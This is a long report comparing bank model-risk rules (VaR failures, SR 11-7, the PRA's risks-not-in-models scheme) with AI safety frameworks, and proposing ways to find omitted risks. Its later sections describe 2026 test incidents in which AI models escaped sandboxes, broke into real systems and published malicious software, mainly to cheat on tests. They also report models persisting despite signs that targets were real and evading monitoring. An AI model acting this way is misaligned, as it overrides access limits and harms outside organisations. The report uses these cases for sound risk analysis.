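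The office argued that the old model overstated its risk, and the new model's lower number didn't necessarily make it worse. But staff ran the new model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and JPMorgan's inquiry later found a mistake in a formula. To measure how much a price had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a price rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, while the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The sum is always twice the average, so the mistake halved every movement calculated this way, and VaR is proportional to the size of those movements.

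The mistake was in something the model included, but the model also had an important omission. VaR normally assumes that a bank can sell at close to the market price, and JPMorgan's positions were too large for that. Other traders could see that the bank would eventually have to sell, so they had an incentive to wait for a lower price.

JPMorgan had many more warnings than UBS. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. In February, a different measure estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. The two figures are so close partly by luck, but the measure was clearly more informative than VaR. The office instead believed the VaR figure, which allowed it to continue trading.

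In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to its old risk model and corrected the Chief Investment Office's average value at risk (VaR) for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

### Silicon Valley Bank: an assumption about depositors

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, who deposited heavily during the boom of 2020 and 2021. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise because new bonds then pay more.

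Banks often measure this danger through the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. The result depends heavily on how long depositors will leave their money. A deposit that pays little interest and stays for years becomes more valuable to the bank as rates rise, because borrowing the same money elsewhere would cost more. In the calculation, that gain offsets some of the loss on bonds.

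An invented bank shows how much difference this makes. It has $100 million of bonds, $90 million of deposits and so $10 million of equity. Each side has a duration, in years, which is roughly the percentage by which its value falls when rates rise by one percentage point. Then, for a rise of one point,

loss of equity ≈ 1% × (bonds × their duration − deposits × their duration)

If the bonds have a duration of four years and the bank assumes one year for deposits, it would calculate a loss of $4 million − $0.9 million = $3.1 million, or 31% of its equity. If it assumes three years for deposits, it would calculate a loss of $4 million − $2.7 million = $1.3 million, or 13%. A bank with an internal limit of 20% could therefore end a breach by changing this one assumption, while keeping the same bonds and depositors.

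Silicon Valley Bank did much the same in 2022, when it began assuming that its deposits would stay longer. *Additional Topics*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, mentions a report from the last quarter of 2021 that already showed the bank in breach of its limits on this measure. The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could find enough cash in a crisis. According to *Key Takeaways*, from the same review, the bank changed its assumptions in both areas to reduce the measured risk rather than fully address the underlying risk. It also removed hedges against rising rates because it was focused on short-run profits and on protecting itself from a fall in rates.

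Silicon Valley Bank had measures for both interest rates and deposits, but it gave too little weight to the chance that both would go wrong together. Higher rates reduced the value of the bonds it held and coincided with a slowdown in the technology sector, so customers needed their cash back just when the bank could least afford to sell its bonds. Most of the deposits were also above the limit for government insurance, which gave customers a reason to withdraw their money early. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold securities and wanted to raise capital. Depositors took out more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to go the day after. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The government's deposit insurer first estimated the cost to its fund at about $20 billion.

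The bank's managers knew about the breach but did not give the board adequate information about the bank's risks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they made no formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for this risk when the bank failed.

### Did the models fail, or did the banks misuse them?

Some people defend VaR by saying that it did what its designers intended, which was to estimate how much a trading desk might lose on a fairly ordinary day in markets where the desk can sell quickly. They blame the banks that used it for assets nobody was buying. UBS came close to this view in 2008, when it took its American mortgage positions out of its daily VaR. The bank called VaR "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable tool for controlling them, as Risk.net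 reported in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*.

There is a good deal of truth in this. If each day's losses are independent, VaR grows with the square root of the time it takes to sell:

VaR over T days = one-day VaR × √T

A one-day VaR of $7 million becomes about $111 million over a trading year of 250 days. UBS's traders wrongly believed they could sell $50 billion of super seniors at short notice. A bank that treats a one-day figure as the most it could lose on an asset it may have to hold for a year will badly underestimate its possible losses, even if the model includes every risk factor.

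But a longer period would not have helped UBS. The reported risk on its hedged positions was about zero, and multiplying that by 16 still gives about zero. The model left out the factor that caused the losses, whatever period it covered. The defence works better for JPMorgan, whose positions were so large that they were slow to sell, though it doesn't excuse the spreadsheet. It hardly applies to Silicon Valley Bank. Bankers designed the economic value of equity to reveal a long-term mismatch between bonds and deposits, and it had revealed the bank's mismatch before the bank changed the assumption.

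Removing a risk from a measure that doesn't fit it is harmless only if something else covers that risk. Taking the mortgages out of VaR was reasonable, but the daily figure then no longer covered UBS's most troublesome assets, so the bank needed some other limit on them. OpenAI was in a similar position when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission partly accepts another defence, that these failures look obvious only in hindsight. It notes that almost every other firm in the market made the same errors and that supervisors missed the danger too. Yet some of UBS's competitors had begun to cut back in the third quarter of 2006, so it was possible to be worried a year before the crisis. The Commission still concluded that UBS had broken its legal duty to conduct its business properly.

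### What the 2011 guidance failed to prevent

In April 2011, US regulators issued guidance on model risk that asked banks, among other things, to have independent staff test and criticise their models. JPMorgan changed its model nine months after the guidance, and Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumption about deposits eleven years after it. UBS's losses came before the guidance, so they aren't evidence of whether it worked.

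JPMorgan itself deserves most of the blame. As the guidance called for, a group independent of the traders reviewed the new model. But the group approved a model that depended on hand-copied spreadsheets, while the office was over its limit and wanted a lower number. The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had received reports that mentioned the breach and the coming model change, but it didn't question either at the time. In January 2013 it ordered the bank to improve its management of model risk.

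Supervisors were more at fault over Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve describes its own supervision as "too deliberative" and too concerned with gathering more evidence. It had rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly noting weak risk management, and those ratings made it harder to downgrade the bank later. The bank came under stricter standards in 2021 because of its size, but it had a long time to meet them, and its new supervisors needed time to get to know it. The Federal Reserve also blames a 2018 law and its own decision to relax the rules for banks of this size. It says stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have prevented its failure.

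The guidance seems to have failed because so much depended on someone choosing to act, not because its advice was bad. A bank that had followed it in earnest would have asked much harder questions about the spreadsheet and the deposit assumption. But unless a reviewer or a supervisor objected, a bank could bring in a new model during a breach, report that the breach was over, and take on more risk the next day. A simple rule might have helped more than better advice. For instance, a bank could be required to keep reporting the old figure beside the new one, and to keep to the old limit, until someone outside the business had explained the difference. At JPMorgan, the office would then have remained in breach at $132 million, and the traders would have had to get permission openly to go on buying.

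Two failures are weak evidence about guidance that applied to many banks for fifteen years. Reviewers may have prevented other losses by rejecting bad models, but those successes would not have led to Senate committee reports. The two cases do show that a bank can have a written procedure, an independent review and a supervisor who has received the figures, and still lose billions on a risk that several of its own staff had pointed out. Meanwhile, British supervisors had begun to make omissions directly costly by requiring banks to hold capital against risks missing from their VaR models.

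## How bank supervisors handle risks outside the model

American supervisors have mostly tried to improve the models banks already use. British supervisors also make banks list what their models leave out and hold capital against it. Capital is a bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The British scheme is closer to what an AI safety framework needs, and AI companies could copy much of it, including the list and the quarterly review. The capital requirement is harder to copy, because money can't repair many of the harms that frameworks are meant to prevent.

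### The American guidance of 2011

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), was the standard American text for fifteen years. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. It defines a model as any quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into numerical estimates, even if the inputs are expert opinions. Under that definition, SaferAI's ransomware estimate would be a model, but a rating such as "very low" would not. The guidance still expects banks to apply rigorous controls to their verbal assessments.

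Banks were supposed to validate each model, which means checking that it works as intended, and to review it at least once a year. Validation had three parts:

- Reviewers examine the model's theory, data and assumptions.
- Staff monitor the model in use, for example by comparing it with other models and recording how often people overrule it.
- The bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. If they differ, it tries to find out whether the model omits an important factor, contains some other error, or was merely unlucky.

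The guidance relies heavily on effective challenge, which means criticism of a model by people who have a reason to look for faults, enough technical knowledge to find them, and enough influence to get the model changed. People who use a model are less dependable critics because they seldom object to results that help them, such as a sudden drop in a trader's reported risk. A bank can show that its reviewers have influence by pointing to cases where their work led it to change a model or restrict its use. An outsider could ask an AI company for the same kind of evidence about its thresholds and threat models.

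Banks also had to consider their models together, since several can fail at once if they depend on the same data or assumptions. For example, a bank's mortgage model and its bond model might both assume that house prices won't fall nationwide. Each model might pass its own review, because neither reviewer would see that the other model relies on the same assumption.

One person or team kept an inventory of all the bank's models, including those in development or recently retired. Each entry recorded what the model was for, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, who was responsible for it, and when the bank had last validated it.

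### What changed in April 2026

The replacement, SR 26-2, keeps most of these ideas but reduces the guidance from 21 pages to 12. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell compared the two texts in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and described a shift towards flexibility and general principles. These are the main differences:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
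|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory and assumptions to produce estimates | Only complex methods, not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Which banks | All banks under Federal Reserve or OCC supervision, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
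| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice on pay, authority and reporting lines | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Role of the board | Approves the bank's policy each year, or delegates this | No specific duties |
| Inventory | A bank-wide list with suggested contents | Common industry practice, with the contents left to the bank |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
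| Consequences of ignoring the guidance | Unclear | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The last row has probably attracted the most attention. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The change is smaller than it seems, because the 2011 guidance wasn't formally binding either, and supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank into unsafe practices or breaks the law. But a supervisor who finds that a bank has skipped an independent review will now presumably have to show that this was unsafe, rather than point to the guidance. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to act even under the old text, so the new one may well make early intervention rarer.

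Two smaller changes bear on what happened at JPMorgan. The new guidance omits the 2011 instruction to test a revised model alongside the original and compare both with actual results. Under the new guidance, an "urgent business need" may also justify using an unvalidated model if the bank takes precautions, such as limiting its use. The old guidance allowed temporary exceptions too, but a trading desk that has exceeded its risk limit will nearly always think it urgently needs a new model.

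There is a good argument for the lighter approach. A bank that has to review hundreds of models every year may review most of them superficially. SR 26-2 instead encourages banks to concentrate on the models that matter most, based on each model's purpose and how much business depends on it. For an unimportant model, a bank may only need to identify it and watch for signs that it is becoming important. Anthropic gave a similar reason for testing its AI models less often but more thoroughly.

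The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to defend. It applies to AI that banks use, such as an agent that approves payments, and doesn't affect the companies that develop AI. The agencies excluded this technology because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and they expect banks to rely on their general risk management instead. Under the 2011 guidance, by contrast, a bank that lacked the data to validate a new model properly was supposed to warn the model's users and add other controls.

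Some banks had already done more than the new guidance calls for. Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating generative AI by default before April. The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies would soon request information about banks' use of AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned.

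### Why an inventory of models isn't enough

Neither version of the guidance fixes the most important gap for omitted risks, which is that an inventory of models doesn't list risks nobody has modelled.

Suppose a bank keeps an inventory of its 200 models, with an owner and a review date for each. The bank also owns bonds that would lose much of their value if a foreign government abandoned its fixed exchange rate, and none of the models covers this risk. The inventory could be complete, with every review up to date, without including the exchange rate risk. An auditor checking the inventory would look for missing models and might overlook this risk.

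Banks that follow the guidance would catch some omissions. A good reviewer will ask what a model leaves out, and comparing the model's output with actual results may reveal a missing factor once it has caused losses. But both checks start from an existing model, so no reviewer is responsible for finding a risk that has little to do with any of the bank's models. Similarly, keeping a perfect list of an AI company's safety tests would not make anyone responsible for finding risks unrelated to those tests.

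### How British banks pay for missing risks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, approaches the problem from the other side. Banks need its permission to calculate their market-risk capital with their own models. Those that have it must also look for risks not in VaR, or RNIV, and hold extra capital against them. The terms for 2027 are in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk* (2026), a supervisory statement also known as SS13/13. The scheme works like this:

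1. At least once a quarter, the bank searches systematically for risks that its models miss or capture poorly. These include missing risk factors, interactions between factors, and events that could hurt the business.
2. The PRA reviews the results and can require the bank to add more factors.
3. For each factor, the bank calculates a VaR if it has suitable data. It also calculates a stressed VaR, which uses data from a period of severe financial stress.
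4. Where those calculations aren't appropriate, the bank uses a stress test. It supposes that the factor changes sharply and works out how much it would lose. The test must be at least as cautious as the bank's treatment of similar factors in its models.
5. The bank adds up the results for all the factors. It can't reduce the total on the grounds that a loss on one factor might coincide with a gain on another.
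6. It holds extra capital based on the average of these results over three months.

The bank in the previous section modelled share prices but left out an exchange rate. The next table adds a separate VaR for that exchange rate to the bank's figures. For simplicity, it leaves out stressed VaR and the multipliers that turn these measures into capital.

| Portfolio | VaR from the model | VaR for the exchange rate | Total | True VaR |
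|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $7.0 million | $9.3 million | $16.3 million | $11.65 million |
| After hedging | $1.2 million | $9.3 million | $10.5 million | $9.4 million |
| Hedged, then made six times as large | $7 million | $56 million | $63 million | $56 million |

The bank's capital now depends on the exchange rate, so it can no longer increase that risk without holding more capital. The total is also too high in every row, by 40% for the original portfolio, because simple addition treats the worst losses on shares and on the exchange rate as if they happened together. The PRA seems to prefer a total that is too high to one that is too low, and the bank can avoid the excess by including the exchange rate in its main model.

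The stress test is for cases where past data would mislead. Suppose the bank holds $50 million of bonds in a currency that a government has kept fixed against the dollar for ten years. A VaR based on those ten years would be zero. If the bank instead assumes that the government abandons the fixed rate and the currency falls by 30%, the loss is $15 million, and the bank has to use a risk measure at least that large. The bank doesn't need to know how likely the fall is, but it does have to choose a severe enough one, and a bank that thinks the currency is safe will be tempted to choose a small one.

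Two other rules make it harder to lower the figure for convenience. The bank averages its results over three months, so it gains little by cutting a position just before the quarter ends. Monthly results of $12 million, $12 million and $3 million average $9 million, not $3 million. The bank must also tell the PRA in advance about any change to its method that would alter its total market-risk capital by 5% or more, or its RNIV capital by 10% or more. If it held £500 million for market risk, including £60 million for RNIV, it would have to give notice of a change that cut its RNIV capital by £6 million.

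### One list of limitations from 2028

In January 2028 the PRA will replace RNIV with risks not in models, or RNIM. By then, banks will be moving from VaR to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Unlike VaR, expected shortfall reflects how bad those days are, but it still covers only the factors in the model.

The most useful addition is a single inventory of everything that limits the models' reliability. Under the version of the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk* (2026) that applies from 2028, a bank must be able to show this inventory readily to its senior managers and to the PRA. It has to include:

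- risk factors that the bank uses to set prices but whose changes its risk models don't capture
- fixed numbers that experts chose by judgement
- the way the bank fitted its models to data, including any proxy data
- simplified pricing methods that differ from those the traders use
- the way the bank applies past market movements to today's prices

This inventory lists the limitations of models, rather than the models themselves as an American inventory does. The bank must update the analysis at least quarterly and have a formal process for explaining the limitations to senior managers. If it uses a quantitative model to measure a risk missing from its other models, a team independent of the developers should review that model too.

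Banks will also have to exclude RNIM amounts from the VaR figure they use for back-testing, which counts the days when losses exceed VaR. This is sensible because including them would make such days rarer and could hide that the model was getting worse.

The new scheme is more lenient in two ways. The PRA may allow a bank to offset some missing risks against others if it has evidence that this is prudent. A bank will also need to hold capital only against the missing risks it considers material (large enough to matter). Omissions that look immaterial individually can add up to a large total, as can the risks that AI frameworks leave out, but the inventory should still show all of them.

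Banks have had a long time to prepare, since the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Market risk* (2023) contained a near-final version of RNIM four years before the start date. The scheme belongs to a larger set of international rules that British authorities have delayed more than once. HM Treasury's *Applying the FSMA 2000 model of regulation to the CRR* describes legislation to postpone the parts on market-risk models. The PRA attributed an earlier delay partly to uncertainty about when the United States would adopt the same rules. Companies that compete internationally are likely to object to costly AI rules for the same reason.

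### What the scheme costs, and how well it works

How much capital RNIV adds is hard to tell, because banks report the amounts to the PRA but the supervisory statement gives no industry total. Risk.net's *NatWest's modelled market RWAs up 10% on RNIV backstop* gives one example, from a single quarter, probably in 2022. NatWest's risk-weighted assets for market risk, a measure that counts riskier positions more heavily, rose from £7.3 billion to £8 billion under its own models. RNIV accounted for £601 million of the rise. At the basic international minimum of 8%, that would mean about £48 million of extra capital.

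NatWest added the charge while it refined its VaR model, which is how the scheme is supposed to work: a bank holds extra capital against a known weakness until it has fixed it. The American guidance of 2011 also suggested extra capital as one way to allow for model risk, but left the choice to the bank. It warned that the extra capital could become an excuse not to improve the model. That seems most likely when holding the capital costs less than improving the model.

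Public criticism of RNIV seems fairly mild. In 2020 the PRA proposed that banks calculate their RNIV measures weekly, and all six organisations that responded asked for monthly calculation, at least for some risks (Prudential Regulation Authority, *Market risk*, 2020). The current text requires monthly calculation. The industry bodies ISDA and IIF complained of "excessively conservative capital requirements" in their *Response to PRA CP17/25 on Adjustments to Basel 3.1 Market Risk Framework*, but about the wider trading rules. A similar complaint would be fair against the ban on offsetting. If a bank buys a currency that tends to rise when the shares it holds fall, and its model omits the exchange rate, the bank has to hold extra capital for a position that reduces its risk.

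The scheme's greatest weakness is that it depends on banks to report their own omissions. A bank that finds a new omission may have to hold more capital, so its staff have a reason not to look hard. The PRA can add factors itself, but only if its staff think of them. RNIV might have limited UBS's losses if someone had listed a sudden fall in AAA securities, but UBS had rejected such assumptions as unrealistic, and its supervisors missed the danger too. The scheme also covers only market-risk models, so it wouldn't have applied to Silicon Valley Bank's assumption about its depositors.

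### How much carries over to AI companies

Most of the procedure would carry over easily because it doesn't require price data or capital. An AI company could keep one list of the limitations of its risk assessments, update it every quarter, show it to senior managers, and have independent people criticise it.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that use AI agents. Both are economists in the Federal Reserve system, writing in their own names. They think the organisational side of model risk management transfers almost intact, with some adjustments. For example, independent testing is harder because attackers adapt and an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. They propose replacing the model inventory with a register of agents, graded by how independently each one acts, how far its actions reach,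 and whether anyone can reverse them. This would be useful, but like a model inventory, it could still omit a harm that nobody has connected with any agent.

Banks' methods of measurement transfer less well to AI companies. A bank can express every loss in pounds or dollars, and it has years of daily prices for most risk factors. An AI company has to compare deaths, stolen data and damaged elections, mostly without a record of past cases. Nagaraj and Lee argue that any fixed rate of exchange between such harms contains a hidden value judgement. They are right, but a company also makes a value judgement when it spends its safety budget on one of these harms. It could keep separate totals for deaths and for money, and explain how it weighed them.

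The lack of data makes the PRA's stress test more useful to AI companies than its VaR calculation. Banks use the test as a fallback, but AI companies would have to use it as their normal method for most omitted risks, because they can often estimate how bad an event would be long before they can estimate its probability.

Adding the results together is also less safe for AI than for banks. In the bank example, addition gave a total that was too high, but with AI, one cause can make several things worse at once. An attacker who takes over an AI agent may hide the agent's actions, give it access to more systems, and make it more likely to do something harmful. In a simulation with invented parameters, Nagaraj and Lee found that the expected loss was 2.1 times the figure calculated by treating these effects as independent. An AI company that assesses its omitted risks separately and adds them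 up should therefore treat the total as a possible underestimate.

The comparison is weakest for capital. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why capital has no equivalent for AI agents. The harms have no common unit. The available protections, such as human review and limits on access, aren't interchangeable the way money is. And some harms are irreversible, so a reserve can't undo them. They also prove that no amount of detection or repair can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that reviewers can't stop the harmful action before it happens, so it is less relevant when they have time to.

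Their argument is convincing for an epidemic but less so for ransomware. If a small firm loses $0.8 million in an attack, $0.8 million in compensation makes up for most of the damage. Besides absorbing losses, capital makes risky business more expensive, which gives a bank a reason to do less of it. Legal liability, compulsory insurance, or a limit on how widely it may release a model could give an AI company a similar reason to take fewer risks. Insurance isn't ready for this role. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in coverage.

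Without some such cost, an AI company has too little reason to deal with its omissions, since much of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose that a precaution costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which the company would suffer only $2 million. The precaution is worthwhile for society, but a company that considers only its own losses won't pay for it. Nagaraj and Lee find the same problem among firms whose AI systems can spread harm to one another, and in their model it gets worse the further the harm can spread. Bank failures also hurt outsiders, which is one reason why governments don't let banks decide for themselves how much capital to hold. The problem is therefore an argument for outside supervision of AI companies, and the British scheme is still relevant to them.

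A supervisor like the PRA would make a large difference because it can read a bank's list of risks outside the model, order additions to it, and refuse to let the bank offset one risk against another. The European code of practice does something similar by naming four risks that no signatory can leave out, but it sets the same minimum for every company, whereas the PRA responds to what each bank has missed. Without such a supervisor, a company can leave the most awkward omissions off its own list.

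Banks can also find omissions more easily than AI companies can. A bank has to know what affects a trade's value in order to price it, so it can compare the factors it uses for pricing with those in its risk model. Any factor used only for pricing is a candidate for RNIM, and the PRA puts such factors first in its inventory. AI companies have no ready-made list of what could go wrong to compare with their threat models, so they have to assemble one from other sources.

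## How to find omitted risks

A company can look for risks missing from its safety framework in six main ways. It needs to use several, because each misses risks that others catch. A series of incidents in 2026 is a good test of these methods. While developers were testing AI models, the models broke into real organisations' systems, and the developers had not prepared for their tests to cause this kind of harm.

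The table gives the methods in a sensible order. The costs are rough guesses for a large developer.

| Step | Omissions it finds best | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the framework with wider risk lists and rivals' frameworks | Known risks that the company excluded or never discussed | A few days of one person's time | Anything missing from every list |
| 2. Question the assumptions behind each threat model | Risks that the company wrongly believes are under control | About a day of several experts' time per threat model | Assumptions that nobody notices making |
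| 3. Trace hazards through the whole system | Harm from training, testing, internal use and contractors | Weeks of engineers' time | Slow changes in society |
| 4. Test models without a fixed target | Unexpected model behaviour | Skilled testers, computing power and the danger of the tests themselves | Harm that depends on many people or companies |
| 5. Study incidents and near misses | Risks that have begun to appear | Searching very large records | Harm with no precedent |
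| 6. Ask staff and outside experts | Risks that somebody knows about but the company hasn't acted on | Little money, but outsiders need access | Things people are afraid to report |

### When a safety test does the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

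Anthropic then checked its own records and eventually found four similar cases. An outside partner had built all the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

Other organisations had the same problem. A news report posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) describes a Meta model that entered another organisation's system after a testing company made a configuration mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also had an incident with Mythos 5. Its testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

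OpenAI's frameworks came close to covering this risk. The 2025 Preparedness Framework warned that a capable model might get past isolation and monitoring. But for models with High cyber capability, it required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a research test may not count as one. The Frontier Governance Framework, published less than two months before the incident, covers models OpenAI has released, but covers internal models only "in some cases". The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only.

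In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models without any safeguards, because it wanted to know the worst they could do. Such a test is more informative than a test of the finished product, but it is also more dangerous, because a model without safeguards can do more damage if it gets out.

Anthropic's minimum list of threat models includes misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which could be read to include a cyber test with a live internet connection. But Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. Both companies had therefore recognised the general danger of a model acting against their wishes, but had not fully considered it in their own tests.

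### Compare the framework with other lists

A company can start most easily with a spreadsheet that has a row for each risk on a wider list and a column for each company's framework. Ziosi and colleagues name several public lists, including the AI Risk Repository and the AI Risk Atlas. For each blank in its own column, the company records which other policy covers the risk and why the framework doesn't. If nobody can give a reason, the company has found a risk that it left out without deciding to.

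There is good evidence that companies can find known risks they have omitted by reading each other's frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks, only Google's covered all four of the areas they suggested: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Any of the other eleven companies could have found at least one area to consider adding by reading Google's framework.

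The method is much weaker if every company has the same blind spot, such as the lack of a process for finding new kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues also cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that a long list can seem complete when it isn't.

Broad headings can also hide omitted risks. In June 2026, a reviewer could have seen "loss of control" in OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework and marked it as covered, although neither of OpenAI's frameworks clearly covered a research model escaping from a test. Comparing threat models, including the stage of a model's life at which each one begins, is safer than comparing headings.

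### Question the assumptions

Every threat model depends on assumptions, many of them unwritten. The people who know a threat model best can list its assumptions and ask what would happen if each were false, even if that seems unlikely. The next table lists the assumptions behind a cyber test, what would happen if each were false, and what happened in 2026.

| Assumption | If it is false | What happened |
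|---|---|---|
| The test has no connection to the internet | The model can attack real systems | It was false in all four Anthropic cases, and OpenAI's models found a way out |
| A model that can't solve a task will give up | It may look for the answer elsewhere | OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible |
| Models working on separate tasks stay separate | They can share discoveries and divide the work | This happened at OpenAI but not at Anthropic |
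| A model will stop if it sees signs that its target is real | It may harm real people while claiming to be in a simulation | Mythos 5 carried on despite considerable evidence |
| Somebody would notice | The attack can continue for days | OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover these tests |

OpenAI could have checked the second row in advance. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack. A tester who had asked what a very persistent model would do with an impossible task might have removed them, or given the model a way to report that it was stuck.

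This argument relies on hindsight and doesn't test the method, because the right five assumptions are easy to choose after the event. A company can also ask the right question and dismiss the answer, as UBS did with its mortgage securities. A useful precaution is to have someone other than the threat model's author decide which assumptions are safe.

Checking assumptions one at a time will also miss some combinations of failures. OpenAI's models did so much damage partly because several of these assumptions failed together. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs, which is still few enough to discuss, but 120 groups of three.

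### Trace hazards through the whole system

Companies tend to look for risk in what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks are less systematic about what the model has access to and where it is running. A hazard analysis fills this gap by covering the whole system from training to retirement, including the computers, people and contractors around the model.

One established technique is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Engineers describe how each part of a system should work, then apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to find ways in which it could depart from the plan. For Anthropic's tests, an analysis might have gone like this:

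1. The model should be able to reach one practice machine.
2. The guideword "more" suggests that it might reach other machines too.
3. A possible cause is that a contractor has set up the network wrongly.
4. The consequence is that the model attacks a real company, since attacking is what the test asks of it.
5. A possible safeguard is for someone other than the contractor to check the connection before each test, with an alarm if the model reaches an outside address.

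This method could have revealed the risk before the first test, because it needs neither an earlier incident nor much knowledge of the model. It would probably have given the most warning of any method. The analysis has to include contractors, though, because a company that looked only at its own computers would have missed the cause of Anthropic's four cases and of Meta's.

In a fishbone analysis, a team starts from a harm, such as a model attacking a hospital, and works backwards to what could cause it. This suits uncertain situations, but Koessler and Schuett think it is a poor way to find risks that come from complicated interactions, such as competition between companies. In a structured what-if exercise, which is less formal than a HAZOP, a group uses prompts about things like timing and amount.

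The evidence for these techniques comes mainly from other industries, where engineers have used them for decades. Ziosi and colleagues say that the techniques have had limited use on advanced AI so far, and that they were designed for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour, which an AI model lacks. Some researchers have proposed adaptations for AI, but proposing a method doesn't show that it finds more risks.

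I expect the techniques to work better on a test facility than on the model inside it, because a facility has a network, permissions, alarms and people on duty, much like other engineered systems. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

A full analysis is slow. If a company divides a model's life into eight stages, examines five features of each stage and applies six guidewords to each feature, it has 240 questions to answer. At ten minutes each, they would take a team 40 hours. Most answers will be unimportant, and by the second day a tired team could easily overlook one that matters. It makes sense to begin with the stages where models have the most access and the fewest safeguards.

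### Test without a fixed target

An ordinary evaluation measures an ability that somebody has already thought of. In open-ended testing, people give a model varied tasks and plenty of time, then look for anything surprising in what it does. Some tasks might have missing information, conflicting instructions or no solution.

Anthropic's experience suggests that broad testing can find a type of behaviour but underestimate how bad it could get. Before the 2026 incidents came to light, Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same problems. In a business exercise, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details without good reason. Anthropic considers the 2026 incidents more serious cases of these problems rather than a new kind.

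But Anthropic had never run a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and could not be solved within the rules. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said they were in a simulation, and this time they were right.

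Testers also have to run the model the way the company's researchers do. After its incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. For example, if a model attacked in 20% of research runs, a 100-fold reduction would mean attacks in 0.2% of product runs. A team that did 100 test runs, all on the product, would probably see no attacks and might conclude that the model was safe to use in research.

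A wider search for dangerous behaviour also gives models more chances to behave dangerously. A company should therefore trace the hazards of an open-ended test before running it, so the table lists that step first.

### Study incidents and near misses

Reviewing old records is the method with the strongest evidence from AI companies themselves. Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three previously unreported cases and urged other developers to do similar reviews.

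Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, but this search missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those tests only in August, while preparing material for METR, and one of them contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

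The fourth case was from January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed it then and told other developers, OpenAI would have had a real example to learn from.

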